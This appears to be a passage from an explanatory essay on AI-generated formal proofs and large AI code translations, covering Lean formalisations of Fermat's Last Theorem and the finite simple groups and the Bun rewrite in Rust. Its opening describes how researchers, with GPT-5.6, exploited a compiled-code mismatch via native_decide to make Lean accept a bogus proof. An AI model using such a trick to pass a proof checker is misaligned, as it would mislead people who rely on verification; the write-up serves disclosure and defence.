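Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used GPT-5.6 to find a text-extraction function whose compiled version did not match its logical definition in Lean. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof use the result of compiled code, so the researchers could prove that the same text was both empty and not empty. They used that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual signs of a successful proof.

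The kernel had worked correctly. The command had added an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it beside Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The case also shows the risk of using execution inside a proof, because the run has to match the logic exactly.

Lean has a tool called a comparator that automates the most important of these checks. It confirms that a finished proof establishes the original statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel. It can't determine whether the original statement was the right one.

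### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Two mathematical projects in 2026 removed most doubts about whether AI can write very long proofs. In one, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had turned a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion output tokens. Anthropic's staff wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes suggested what to work on next.

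Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with a platform that recorded which theorems depend on which and stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent could then use a theorem without reading another agent's proof of it.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) described an even longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original argument fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to use a different argument for it in *The Classification of Finite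 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

A reader can trust the Fermat proof without reading 13 million lines. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it can't depend on the trick that Trail of Bits found, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The reader only has to understand that one-line statement and the definitions behind it. Readers of the classification have more to understand, because its statement has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

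Most software is even further from the Fermat case. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on the statement of the theorem, and the agents had a published proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a long-running human project to formalise the same theorem, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result does show that length is no longer the main obstacle to a formal proof, which matters a lot for software.

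### A million lines checked by tests

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and in May 2026 its creator had AI agents translate it from the language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of original code took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model the agents used.

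No formal specification of Bun existed, so the old program served as one. The agents had to reproduce its behaviour, and the checks were as follows:

- At least two AI reviewers looked at each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and tried to find reasons why it was wrong.
- The Rust compiler checked types and memory use.
- The existing test suite ran on six platforms, with about 1.4 million individual checks on one of them.

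Of the checks in this list, the compiler is the closest to a proof checker. In ordinary Rust code, it rules out certain memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it, for every possible run. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must rule out some of these errors instead. In one case, an AI reviewer caught new code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

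Every test passed before the merge, but the new version introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig evaluates the expression inside an `assert` in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which is left out of the released program along with the expression inside it. One such expression also updated a list of files, so the released program stopped updating the list, while the version for developers still worked.

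Predicting execution might not have caught this bug, because a model that confused the two commands when translating the line could confuse them again when simulating it. Running the released program on a suitable test would have exposed the bug.

In another regression, a temporary value left in the code lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Presumably no test came near the new limit, but some users' projects did. An attempt to prove that the two versions behave alike for every input would have failed because of the lower limit.

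#### What the successes leave open

Companies chose to publish these cases, and the reports don't include the number of comparable projects that failed. Readers also can't tell from the reports how much the models relied on learned simulation. Sumner's agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then through failing tests, so they constantly received the results of real checks. The mathematical agents got the same kind of feedback from Lean, and Anthropic notes that Claude also writes numerical simulations to test its ideas.

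### From proofs of theorems to proofs of products

There are few public accounts of AI-written production software with a proof of the whole program. Verification has so far mainly protected small, critical components such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. Even for these components, the proof may not cover the code that runs. Tan gives the example of Cedar, Amazon's language for defining who may access what. Cedar has a formal specification in Lean, and engineers test the production version, written in Rust, against it. These tests could miss differences between the two.

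The amount of proof needed would probably not rule out verifying a project of Bun's size. Tan reports that published verification projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Bun's new version has about 780,000 lines, so at that ratio it would need roughly 2 to 8 million lines of proof, fewer than Claude wrote for Fermat's theorem. The comparison is crude because lines of proof in different languages differ in difficulty, and agents verifying Bun would have no published proof to follow.

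The specification would be the harder part. Bun has to reproduce the behaviour of another JavaScript tool, Node.js, across dozens of modules, and it depends on large C and C++ libraries. A full formal description might be so long that nobody could tell whether it was right, and it would need updating as the product changed.

Components with short specifications are a better place to start. Bun contains many parsers, which turn text into structured data, and its developers now test them continuously with generated inputs. One useful property, which takes one line to state, is that writing data out as text and parsing it again returns the original data. Vest, one of the Verus projects in Zhong and Si's benchmark, already provides verified parsers for binary formats. But a parser and a writer could satisfy this property while using the same wrong format, so the team would still need to test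 them on files from other programs.
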